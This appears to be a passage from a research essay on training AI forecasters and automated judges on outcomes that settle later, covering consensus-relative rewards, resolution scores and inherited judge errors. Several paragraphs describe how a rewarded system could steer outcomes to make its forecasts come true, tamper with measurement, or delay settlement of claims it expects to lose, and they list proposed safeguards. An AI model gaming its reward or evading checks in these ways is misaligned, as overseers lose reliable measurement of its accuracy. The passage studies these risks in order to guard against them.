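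A developer can correct this by rewarding improvement over the consensus instead of the raw score. Repeating a 99% consensus then earns nothing, while reporting 70% when the consensus is 10% earns 0.36 on average. The system still does best by reporting its honest probability, as long as it can't influence the consensus figure. The developer can also reserve part of each training batch for slow claims. Han and colleagues already balance their questions by subject and could also balance them by time to settlement.

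Reddy M and Karmakar suggest rewarding *resolution*, which measures how far forecasts usefully depart from the average rate. In one of their artificial tasks, resolution nearly doubled as more claims settled, so training on outcomes did not make the forecasts vaguer. But the system did not choose its own claims in that task.

A prediction can influence its own outcome. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail, for example, may cause customers to withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts would therefore have an incentive to make the world more predictable, which Reddy M and Karmakar call an open, safety-critical problem. Keeping forecasts sealed until they are settled removes the simplest way for the system to influence outcomes, but it doesn't help if the system can also act on the world, and nobody can use the system's advice while it is sealed.

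The system could also interfere with the measurement, or delay the settlement of claims it expects to be found false. Reddy M and Karmakar propose isolated and randomised test environments, time limits, and settling a random share of claims twice. They have not shown that these safeguards would stop a capable system. Discarding unsettled claims, as *FutureWorld* does, would give such a system the same reason to be evasive as withholding a verdict without penalty would.

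A checker's rejection can also keep a correct claim from being tested. If funders reject a hypothesis, nobody runs the trial that would have vindicated it, and the record of tested claims includes only those that someone already found plausible. Funding tests of a few randomly chosen rejected claims would reveal how often correct ones are rejected. Such tests are affordable for computer programs, but medical trials could be very expensive.

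Finally, a later checker may inherit the earlier one's mistakes. If a developer trains a new judge on an old judge's verdicts and then uses it to re-grade the old rejections, the new judge may confirm many of them for the same bad reasons. The Python experiment gives some idea of the harm from training on faulty verdicts. The language model's verdicts differed from the real test results by an average of 0.321 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scoring model learned from those verdicts, and the model trained with it ended at 0.288 instead of 0.397.

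The best protection against inherited mistakes is to train later checkers on settled outcomes and hide the old verdicts from them when they re-grade claims. The developer can then test each new checker on claims where the outcome overturned the earlier verdict. Fields where claims settle most slowly will have few of these, so the test will be weakest in the fields where an inherited mistake could last longest.
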